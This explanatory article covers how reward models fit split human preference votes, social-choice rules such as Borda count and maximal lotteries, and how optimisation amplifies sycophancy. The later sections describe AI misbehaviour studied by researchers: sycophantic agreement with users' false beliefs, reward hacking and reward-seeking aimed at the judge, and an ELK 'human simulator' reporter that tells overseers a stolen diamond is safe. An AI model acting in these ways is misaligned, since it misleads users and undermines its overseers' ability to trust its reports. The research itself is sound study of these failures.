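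*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on four datasets with several votes per pair. Reward models trained on vote shares had smaller gaps than those trained on majority labels, as the algebra predicts. On a separate benchmark, models trained on the PersonalLLM dataset picked the winner 59.2 per cent of the time with vote shares and 59.5 per cent with majority labels. But their average loss was 0.73 with vote shares and 1.25 with majority labels. A model that gave each response a 50 per cent chance of winning would have had a loss of 0.69, so the model trained on majority labels was far too confident in its predictions.

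Developers can avoid this without calculating vote shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, show that training on one randomly drawn vote per item, redrawn at the start of every pass through the data, has the same expected objective as training on the share. In their tests on images, the two methods did equally well when each image had many votes, and training on individual votes did better when each had only a few.

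Some developers leave out pairs on which raters disagree. The original public release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, excluded examples with strong disagreement. The remaining data contain few split votes for a reward model to learn from.

### Choosing the model that picks the most winners

Developers can also lose the vote share when they test a finished reward model. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, which measures how often the model gives the higher score to the response that a rater chose. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proves that the best possible AI judge standing in for human annotators returns the majority vote if the measure is accuracy, and the average of the annotators' answers if it is root-mean-squared error.

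The reasoning behind their theorem also applies to predictions about a pair of responses, although the theorem is not about reward models. As in the expert checks on raters, always naming the more popular response agrees with more votes (70 per cent) than naming each response in proportion to its support (58 per cent). To calculate squared error, count a vote for the polished response as 1 and a vote for the plain one as 0. If a model gives the polished response a probability q of winning a vote, its average squared error is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². The error is 0.30 when q is 1, 0.25 when q is 0.5, and reaches its minimum of 0.21 when q is 0.7.

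Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, so a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 10. A developer who compares reward models by accuracy alone cannot tell whether any model's scores reflect the three dissenting votes.

The newspaper contest has a similar scoring rule. Readers submit only a list of faces, so one who thinks 70 per cent of entrants prefer face 12 to face 40 picks face 12. The Bradley–Terry loss would instead reward that reader for writing down "70 per cent". Developers who fit a reward model with this loss and then choose among versions by accuracy use two rules with different best answers.

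Training can instead score the stated probability throughout. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes AI judges that give a probability for each pair and receive a reward based on either squared error or the logarithmic penalty. On average, both penalties are lowest when the stated probability equals the true share of votes.

### Learning a share from single votes

The calculation so far assumes that developers know the vote share. Usually they don't, because by convention only one person votes on each pair, as Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. *Judging with Confidence* found most existing datasets too sparse for reliable estimates and used a large AI model to supply the preference labels instead.

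When a pair has only one vote, p is either 0 or 1, and fitting that vote alone would widen the gap without limit. A reward model can predict 70 per cent only by treating similar pairs alike. If its training data include a thousand pairs that each compare a polished response containing a mistake with a plain correct one, and 700 of the thousand votes go to the polished response, a gap near 0.85 fits the votes best.

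This fails if the network is flexible enough to fit each vote separately, because the gaps then become extreme. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) calls this reward overfitting and warns that results proved for unlimited data may not hold when there are few votes relative to the network's parameters.

A reward model that cannot detect the mistake treats the pair about summer like any other comparison between a polished response and a plain one. Suppose polished responses win 90 per cent of votes when they are sound and 70 per cent when they contain an error, and one in ten contains an error. The pooled share is 88 per cent, so the best gap in reward for all these pairs is about 2.0. The dissenting votes slightly lower the reward for polish everywhere, but they don't specifically lower the score of the false claim about the Sun. The reward model can learn from the raters who caught the error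 only if it can recognise errors of that kind itself.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well one popular reward model tracked vote shares. They took 150 pairs from six datasets and asked three people how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. As in Keynes's beauty contest, the task was to predict other people's choices, so someone who liked answer A could still reply that only two in ten would choose it. They used the average of the three replies as the estimated vote share.

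The model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates on prompts with a single correct answer, and at 0.57 on prompts with several acceptable ones. The correlation was also much higher on the four datasets the model had trained on (0.73) than on the other two (0.38), as one would expect if the model has to infer shares from similar pairs. The pair about summer has a single correct answer, which is mildly encouraging. But only 44 pairs were of that kind, and the estimates rest on three people's guesses about what others would say.

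Developers can correct a reward model that is too confident on average, as Liu and colleagues did with two preference datasets. They grouped a model's predictions into bins and replaced each prediction with the share of votes observed in its bin, which brought predictions and votes closer together. But if half the pairs in a bin split 90/10 and the other half 50/50, this correction gives every pair 70 per cent, which is right on average but doesn't distinguish the pairs on which raters mostly agreed from those on which they were evenly split.

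### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can make that distinction. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only combined votes. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters who scored both responses from 1 to 5. They called a pair divided if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Of the pairs, 39 per cent in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were divided.

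Four raters may all prefer the same response even when people in general are divided. If 70 per cent of people prefer one response and nobody declares a tie, four randomly chosen raters will all agree about a quarter of the time.

The researchers examined samples of divided pairs by hand to see why raters disagreed. They concluded that individual taste or unclear prompts influenced more than 75 per cent of disagreements. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38 per cent of the divided pairs sampled from MultiPref and 44 per cent of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in a response played a part in 14 and 24 per cent respectively, and a pair could have several causes. Disagreements like the one over the summer pair are therefore less common, though not rare. In most divided pairs, the minority wanted something different from the response, rather than being right about a fact the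 majority had missed.

The researchers then trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open language model, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. The models' gaps on divided pairs were similar to their gaps on pairs where raters agreed. This was true even of models trained on every individual vote, which should, in the ideal case, have learned the vote shares.

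The averages suggest that keeping the dissenting votes went wrong because it made the model less confident in general, including on pairs where nobody dissented. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response a 79 per cent chance on average. Training on all votes lowered the average to 67 per cent. Where most raters had called a tie, it fell from 66 to 58 per cent. These results are consistent with the algebra, which gives the best fit but does not guarantee that a network trained on a few thousand pairs will find it.

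### Predicting disagreement as well as preference

Zhang and colleagues also built reward models that predict a range of opinion about each response instead of a single score. Their main version gives every response an average reward and a variance, which is larger when people are likely to disagree about the response. The difference between two responses' rewards therefore has a spread too, which the researchers divided into regions. A difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and above 1.5 as a significant one. Training adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted proportion of each verdict matches what raters said. A second version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if it is likely to receive both ones and fives.

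The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the models detected disagreement. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that divided raters gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed, so guessing gives 0.5. For the ordinary models, the researchers treated a smaller reward gap as a sign of more disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
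|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing at detecting disagreement. The best new model on each dataset improved on their AUROC by about 0.16, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a model with an AUROC of 0.648 still ranks a divided pair below an undivided one about 35 per cent of the time. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model can detect disagreement. On MultiPref, the first and third models differ in accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, yet only one of them can detect disagreement to some extent.

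Fang and colleagues prove that votes on which response won cannot determine both the averages and the variances of the rewards. If the polished response's average reward is 1 point higher and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, it gets about 70 per cent of votes. Doubling both numbers gives the same share. Zhang and colleagues also use the strength of each preference, and their fixed boundaries between ties, slight preferences and significant ones help to settle the scale.

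Fang and colleagues instead add two labels to each response, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. Their reward models trained on MultiPref reached 78 to 82 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, against 72 per cent for an ordinary model trained on vote shares. But the labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain may come from the quality judgements of those systems rather than from better handling of disagreement.

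Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove the pairs such a model flags, or treat them separately in training. A good enough model might flag the pair about summer, but it would also flag the many pairs on which people disagree only about length. A developer would still have to check the facts to find out that the polished response was wrong.

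## When more than two responses compete

For a single pair, the best-fitting reward gives the higher score to the response most raters prefer. But when there are three or more responses, one can win a majority against each of the others one-on-one, making it the majority favourite (or Condorcet winner), and still score lower than one of them.

### Why scores follow average win rates

A reward model gives each response a single score, which it uses in every comparison involving that response. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the votes come from a mixed group of raters, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other available responses.

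The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that the response with the higher average win rate gets the higher score. When there are only two responses, the best fit makes the predicted chance of winning equal to the vote share. With more responses, the two numbers can differ for any one pair, but the differences must sum to zero over all of a response's opponents. A response's average predicted chance of winning therefore equals its average actual win rate. Since a higher score means a higher predicted chance against any given opponent, it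 also means a higher average win rate.

The individual predictions can still be wrong, too low against one opponent and too high against another, as long as the errors cancel.

### Five raters and three colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a small example in which the errors change the winner. Five raters compare three answers to a question about the best colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the majority favourite, since three of the five raters prefer it to both red and green.

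If every rater now votes on every pair, red gets five votes against green and two against blue, for a total of seven. Blue gets three against each of the others, for a total of six. Green gets two, both against blue. Red therefore has the highest Borda count and the highest reward, although most raters prefer blue.

Solving for the best fit puts red about 0.30 ahead of blue, and blue about 1.24 ahead of green.

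| Pair | Raters who prefer the first colour | Best-fitting model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

The model's predictions for red's two comparisons average 70 per cent, the same as red's average share of the votes, but the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue. Red's unanimous win over green raises its score, and the model uses that same score to compare red with blue.

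Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. After ordinary preference training, the model answered red almost every time.

### How the pool of responses changes the winner

When the researchers left green out, the trained model answered blue almost every time. Red wins only when green is among the options, even though nobody ranked green first and leaving it out didn't change anyone's preference between red and blue.

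How often green appears also matters. The proof in Halpern and colleagues' survey holds for any pool of responses if the average weights each opponent by its share of the pool. With that weighting, red outscores blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

In preference training, the competing responses usually come from a language model, which may produce one answer in dozens of wordings and another hardly at all. Each rewording counts as a separate competitor. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that adding a near-duplicate can shift the scores substantially, however close the copy is to the original. They also had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three kinds of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave romance the highest average score.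 When the researchers added near-duplicates, art had the highest average instead.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, and with it the scores barely changed in the Paris test. But the remedy needs a measure of how similar two responses are, and the proof assumes many votes on every pair. The researchers caution that their test does not show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

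### The response that nobody ranks last

Suppose the question about summer gets a third answer, which is friendly but vague. It says that summer days are longer and the sunlight stronger, but doesn't explain why. Twenty raters rank all three answers, and 70% of them still put the polished one above the plain one.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Polished, with the error | Vague | Plain and correct |
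| 3 | Vague | Polished, with the error | Plain and correct |
| 3 | Vague | Plain and correct | Polished, with the error |
| 3 | Plain and correct | Vague | Polished, with the error |

More than half of the raters put the polished response first, but it wins 25 votes in all and the vague response wins 26, because the vague response beats the plain one 17 to 3. The plain response, the only one that explains summer correctly, wins 9.

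Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring "breadth of acceptability". They mention the classic complaint that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Here the bland option happens to contain no falsehood. But if the pool also held two near-copies of the polished response, that response would have the highest average win rate.

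Keynes's contest counts opinions differently from a reward model, though neither count depends on which answer is right. If each newspaper reader sent in a single favourite face, a face that everyone found fairly pretty but nobody found prettiest would get no votes. When only first choices count, blue beats red 3 to 2 with or without green, and the polished response beats the vague one 11 to 6. A reward model and a second-degree entrant could therefore pick different winners even if both estimated average opinion perfectly.

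### Votes and average benefit

Broad acceptability might still suit developers if it tracked how much people benefit on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does if the hidden influences on how much each person benefits vary independently and in the same way for every response. Borda count then ranks responses by average utility, the benefit to each person expressed as a number. Random slips of judgement would roughly meet this condition.

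The condition fails when one response matters far more to some people than to others. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant that helps school students apply to college, and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 50 units for the other 20 per cent. Average utility rises by 9.2 units, but only 20 per cent of users vote for the information.

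A rater casts one vote per comparison, however much is at stake for them. In effect, the votes record where each person ranks a response, not how much they would benefit from it. The paper acknowledges that this also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and that catering to them could be dangerous.

Improving the fitting procedure would not solve the problem in general, because even unlimited comparisons can leave the ranking by average utility undetermined. The five raters' votes, for example, are consistent with either blue or red having the highest average utility. Blue has it if the three who prefer blue care passionately, and red has it if those three can barely tell blue from red while the other two can't stand blue.

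### Misreporting to change the result

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters who care about the outcome a reason to lie. Suppose the three raters who prefer blue realise that red is its only serious rival. If one of them votes for green over red, red drops to 6 and ties with blue. If two do, blue wins 6 to 5.

Like Keynes's entrants, these raters have to predict how others will vote, but they do it to change the result rather than to match it. When the first of them votes for green over red, all four colleagues vote the other way, so the rater would earn nothing for that vote under a scheme that paid for agreement. Such a scheme leads raters who want the payment to hide unpopular opinions, while a rater who wants to change the result may report an opinion that nobody holds.

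Someone paid by the hour to judge strangers' conversations may not care which response wins. The incentive probably matters more for people with a stake in the topic, such as campaigners or companies that supply feedback on their own products.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined a method meant to maximise raters' average welfare. They found that, in the worst case, a single rater could make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

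They also proved that, with k raters, any method that makes honesty every rater's best strategy can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses an old theorem about elections, under which such a method must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest taking a median of the raters' estimated preferences, which removes most of the incentive to lie if the data and the available policies meet some further conditions.

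Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategic voting less pressing when there are very many possible responses and the outcome is a set of scores instead of one winner. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses a different model of training, in which raters whose choices contain no randomness gain nothing in the limit by lying about which response they prefer. Raters whose choices are partly random can still gain by making a preference look stronger or weaker than it is. These results do not cover a plain Borda count, where the raters who prefer blue gain by reversing a vote.

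### Rules that respect majorities

Some developers already use a rule that would pick blue, perhaps without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model fitted to majority labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that preference training follows the majority if only one person labels each comparison. Using one label per comparison is the usual practice, but a reward model that pools many similar pairs probably still fits the share of people who prefer each response.

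Another approach starts from axioms, properties that any reasonable voting rule should have. One of the weakest is unanimity, which requires one response to score higher than another if everybody prefers it. Borda count satisfies unanimity, but real reward models compute all their scores from shared features and can't set each one freely. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that such a model can give the lower score to a response that every voter prefers. Their voters are written principles such as helpfulness and honesty. The fit favours comparisons that are common or that involve large differences between responses, so it can misorder two responses that differ only slightly, even when every voter agrees on which is better.

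They prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer. For linear models, spreading comparisons evenly restores unanimity under idealised assumptions, but the scores may still contradict the majority's ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also found violations of the majority's ranking, even when every pair was compared equally often.

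Dai and Fleisig question how well voting axioms apply to reward models. In an election, voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates. Each rater, however, sees only a small sample of responses, and the reward model must score responses that no rater has seen. Some requirements, such as electing whoever most voters rank first, have no clear meaning when the aim is not to choose a single winner.

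Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing single scores with a maximal lottery, which assigns each response a probability so that a response drawn from the lottery gets, on average, at least half the votes against any alternative. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the lottery always picks it. Otherwise it spreads the probability over several responses. Suppose one rater ranks red over blue over green, a second ranks green over red over blue, and a third ranks blue over green over red. Two of the three then prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so the maximal lottery gives each colour a one-in-three chance.

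Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model towards the same target. It looks for the policy π with the best result against its most successful opponent π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. In the colour experiments, a method of this kind answered blue almost every time, with or without green. When the three raters' preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary training settled on green.

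Those experiments used one prompt and three one-word answers. Exact copies of a response do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however similar they are. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on inferring people's real preferences from their choices between two texts, and that the right answer may vary with the context of a conversation.

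The majority can still be wrong. The polished response, which gives a false explanation, is the majority favourite among the twenty raters who ranked answers about summer, so a maximal lottery picks it every time. Borda count picks the vague response, which is better than the false one.

### How much average benefit training can lose

The case for Nash learning is stronger if the aim is average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They let utilities run from 0 to 1 and assume that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, where η (their β) sets how closely votes follow utility. At η = 5, a rater choosing between responses with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better one 99 per cent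 of the time. If the utilities are 0.1 and 0, the rater still picks the better one 62 per cent of the time.

A tenfold increase in benefit can therefore raise the chance of a vote by little more than half. Suppose 20 per cent of users gain 1 from response A and nothing from any other response, while the other 80 per cent gain 0.1 from every response except A. A wins almost exactly half the votes against each other response, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many responses and each person judges only one pair, a training method can identify A as the best response only by luck.

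Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at η = 5, or below about η/2 when η is large. Nash learning matches this limit, but ordinary preference training does worse. If nothing restricts how far the policy can move, the distortion of ordinary preference training is at least about η for large η, and their upper bound for it at η = 5 is about 6.4.

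Training usually also has to keep the policy close to its starting point, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with η. In the example behind this result, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never produces. The other two responses get their scores mainly from comparisons with it, but the policy can realistically produce only those two. A small minority's strong preference then gives the higher score to the response with far lower average utility. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this setting too.

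These are worst cases, not measurements of real systems, and the exponential one occurs only when the pool of responses is very unlike what the starting model produces. Sampling responses from the model being trained, as Lambert advises, would make such a mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can become when the pool matches the starting model's output.

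## What training against the reward does to a split vote

Because three raters caught the error about summer, the polished response's lead in reward is only 0.85. A policy trained against that reward may still give the polished response almost every time. How much its responses reflect the raters' disagreement depends on the optimisation strength β and on how often the policy gave each response before this training.

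### How a modest lead becomes near-certainty

Training usually looks for the policy with the highest average reward, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, so a large β makes moving cheap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build on the known solution to this problem. For a given prompt, the best policy gives response y the probability

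π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting policy, r(y) is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

Z cancels when two responses are compared, so the odds of the polished response against the plain one are the starting odds multiplied by e^(βd), where d is the reward gap. For the pair about summer, e^d is 7/3, the ratio of the votes. If the starting odds are even, β = 1 makes them 7 to 3, and the policy produces the polished response 70 per cent of the time. At β = 5 the odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and the policy produces it 98.6 per cent of the time.

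The penalty keeps the policy from always giving the polished response. Let x be the probability of that response. As x rises, the average reward grows at a constant rate, d. The penalty grows at the rate (1/β) ln(x / (1 − x)), which is zero at an even split and increases without limit as x approaches 1. The policy is best at the value of x where the two rates are equal.

At β = 1, the policy's answers split the same way as the raters' votes, so three in ten explain summer correctly. With the same votes at β = 5, about one in seventy does.

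The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Anything that widens the reward gap before optimisation therefore adds to the effect of optimisation. If the reward model fits the raters' individual votes, the policy gives the polished response 84.5 per cent of the time at β = 2. If it fits majority labels from five raters per pair, the gap widens to 1.64 and the figure rises to 96.3 per cent at the same β.

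Developers can produce a similar effect without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, they sample N responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest reward. If the polished response has the higher reward, users see the plain one only when all N samples are plain. With four samples and a policy equally likely to produce either response, that happens 0.5⁴ of the time, or 6.25 per cent, so users get the polished response the other 93.75 per cent. The size of its lead in reward doesn't matter, just as an entrant in the newspaper contest should pick the most popular faces however small their lead.

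| Raters who prefer the polished response | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 5 | Best of four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 93.75% |
| 70% | 70% | 98.6% | 93.75% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.998% | 93.75% |

### Preference collapse

Researchers call the loss of minority preferences during training "preference collapse", though they don't all mean the same thing by it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* uses the term for the result of dropping the penalty, which amounts to letting β grow without limit. The policy then always gives the highest-scoring response, whether 51 or 99 per cent of raters preferred it. In the example of twenty raters ranking three answers about summer, the policy would give only the vague answer.

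The survey credits the term to Xiao and colleagues, but their *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a collapse caused by a lopsided starting policy, which happens even with the penalty in place. Their formula multiplies each response's starting probability by its predicted share of the votes, which is the solution above at β = 1.

Suppose 70 per cent of raters catch the error this time and vote for the plain response, but the policy starts out giving the polished one 99 per cent of the time. After training at β = 1, it still gives the polished one 97.7 per cent of the time, because its initial tendency outweighs the raters' preference. Raising β to 5 brings the figure down to 59 per cent. If the policy never gives the plain response before training, no value of β can introduce it.

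A developer therefore can't protect a correct minority just by choosing a low β. A low β preserves more of the disagreement among raters, but also more of the starting model's errors.

### When training makes a model agree with mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues apply the same solution to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Imagine that the user who asked about summer adds, "I think it's because we're closer to the Sun, but I'm not sure." Count a response as 1 if it endorses this belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training changes the average by exactly

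(1/Z) × Cov(agreement, e^(βr)),

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses. Agreement grows if agreeing responses tend to have high values of e^(βr), and shrinks if corrections do. The same formula holds for any other behaviour that one can measure, such as length or the use of a particular false claim.

When β is small, the condition simplifies to the mean-gap condition, under which agreement grows if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. At higher β, the mean-gap condition can give the wrong direction of change, because e^(βr) weights the top scores heavily. Suppose corrections all score 0.5, while 95 per cent of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5 per cent score 2, for an average of 0.1. If the policy starts by agreeing half the time, training at β = 1 lowers that to 44 per cent. Training at β = 5 raises it to 99 per cent, and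 almost all of the agreeing responses are then ones that score 2.

Best-of-N selection also favours responses with high scores, but only their rank matters. If no two responses score the same, choosing the highest-scoring of four draws makes a response at the very top of the starting policy's ranking four times as likely, and one at the median half as likely.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the votes. They average the log-odds of the vote over all comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction, because only these comparisons can create a reward gap between the two groups. If the Bradley–Terry model can fit the votes exactly, this average has the same sign as the mean reward gap. For a single pair that splits 70/30, both are 0.85.

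Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without producing a positive gap. If agreeing responses get 60 per cent of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten and 1 per cent in the tenth, the nine contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.09. A clear bias can still produce a positive gap when the reward model's predictions don't match the vote shares exactly. If all the vote shares and predictions lie between 10 and 90 per cent, a bias of 0.85 guarantees a positive gap as long as the predictions are off by less than about 7.6 percentage points on average.

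Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find it more supportive or because they hold the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the shared belief matters most when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, and that having someone else rate them would produce less sycophantic rewards. They did not test this. In either case, the raters vote honestly for the response they themselves prefer, which is Keynes's first degree.

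The result also differs from a beauty contest in which everyone converges on one face. Raters with this bias may reward a response that tells one user a policy works and another that tells a different user it fails. A language model trained on their votes would learn to agree with whoever is asking rather than with average opinion.

### How often the reward favours agreement

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting doubt. In another, the user replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models.

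Responses that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, slightly more often when the user challenged the first answer. The rate was similar across several kinds of reward model. So corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, and training against the reward should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The researchers checked this with best-of-N selection. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the average gap favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This nearly follows from how the selection works, since a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to select it. The result is still informative because the researchers had measured the gaps on a different model's responses, so the pattern might not have carried over. They also found that a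 model was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it.

These tests differ somewhat from ordinary use. The researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the 64 responses of each kind may be more clear-cut than what a policy would write without that instruction. Their theorems also assume unlimited votes and a policy that reaches the ideal solution.

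### A policy that already knows the answer

The formula for the shift includes the product of the policy's starting probabilities of agreeing with the user and of correcting them. Shapira and colleagues point out that this product is close to zero when a policy is confident of the answer whatever the user says, so training hardly changes the policy. Training should also have little effect on a policy that already explains summer by the tilt of the Earth's axis.

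The strength of this protection depends on β. The figures below are for the reward gap of 0.85 and a policy that can choose only between the two responses.

| Starting chance of the polished response | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 21% | 88% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.7% |

At β = 1, a policy that starts out giving the false explanation once in a hundred times barely changes. At β = 5, the same policy ends up giving it two times in five. To resist optimisation that strong, it would have to start with about one error in ten thousand. Knowledge from earlier training therefore protects against mistaken raters, but this protection weakens quickly as developers optimise harder.

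### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They require the trained policy to agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. Among all policies that satisfy this, they pick the one closest to the result of ordinary training, again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They prove that there is only one, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing response. If m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the average among corrections, then

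λ = (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that number is negative.

If the polished response about summer is the only one that agrees and the plain response is the only one that corrects, λ is 0.85, exactly the reward gap. Subtracting λ makes the two rewards equal, so the policy again gives each response half the time. The penalty removes the raters' influence on this point but gives the correct response no advantage, and half of the answers are still false.

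The penalty also needs information that the votes don't contain. It applies only to prompts in which the user holds a false belief, so someone has to know which beliefs are false, and a program has to detect agreement even when a response only hints at it. A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a version with a single λ for all prompts. It cites a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, and they leave open how much of preference training's other benefits it would preserve.

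### Whether the policy anticipates its judges

A policy that gives the polished response 98.6 per cent of the time might work out what most raters will approve of and write that, or it might just have learned to write long, friendly paragraphs. The formula describes only how often the policy gives each response, so it can't be used to determine which of these the network is doing.

A network could learn polish as a habit, without any representation of raters, if polish is correlated with what the reward favours. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology under which a trait spreads to the extent that it is correlated with success. In a simple simulation, a policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts and was rewarded only for the quality of the action. A trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common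 when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, makes the same distinction using two terms that people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend, as when a program with no concept of a reward steered a boat in circles to collect points. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will score highly and acting on the conclusion. A reward-seeking model can behave exactly as intended while it expects its judge to notice misbehaviour.

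Training can give a policy a habit of polish by selecting responses that suit average opinion. In Keynes's contest, such a policy is more like a face that happens to suit the entrants' taste than like an entrant. A reward-seeking policy is like an entrant playing at the second degree, because it estimates what the judge wants and picks its response accordingly.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why training on human judgements might favour the second kind. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part predicts what the cameras will show, and another, the reporter, answers people's questions about the diamond. Developers train the reporter on simple situations, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

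Eliciting Latent Knowledge describes two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator reports what the system has worked out. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. If a thief steals a diamond and tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond in place, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

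If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so the training data don't favour either one. If people make any mistakes, the simulator has a lower loss because it copies those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they consider the problem serious enough with perfect labels.

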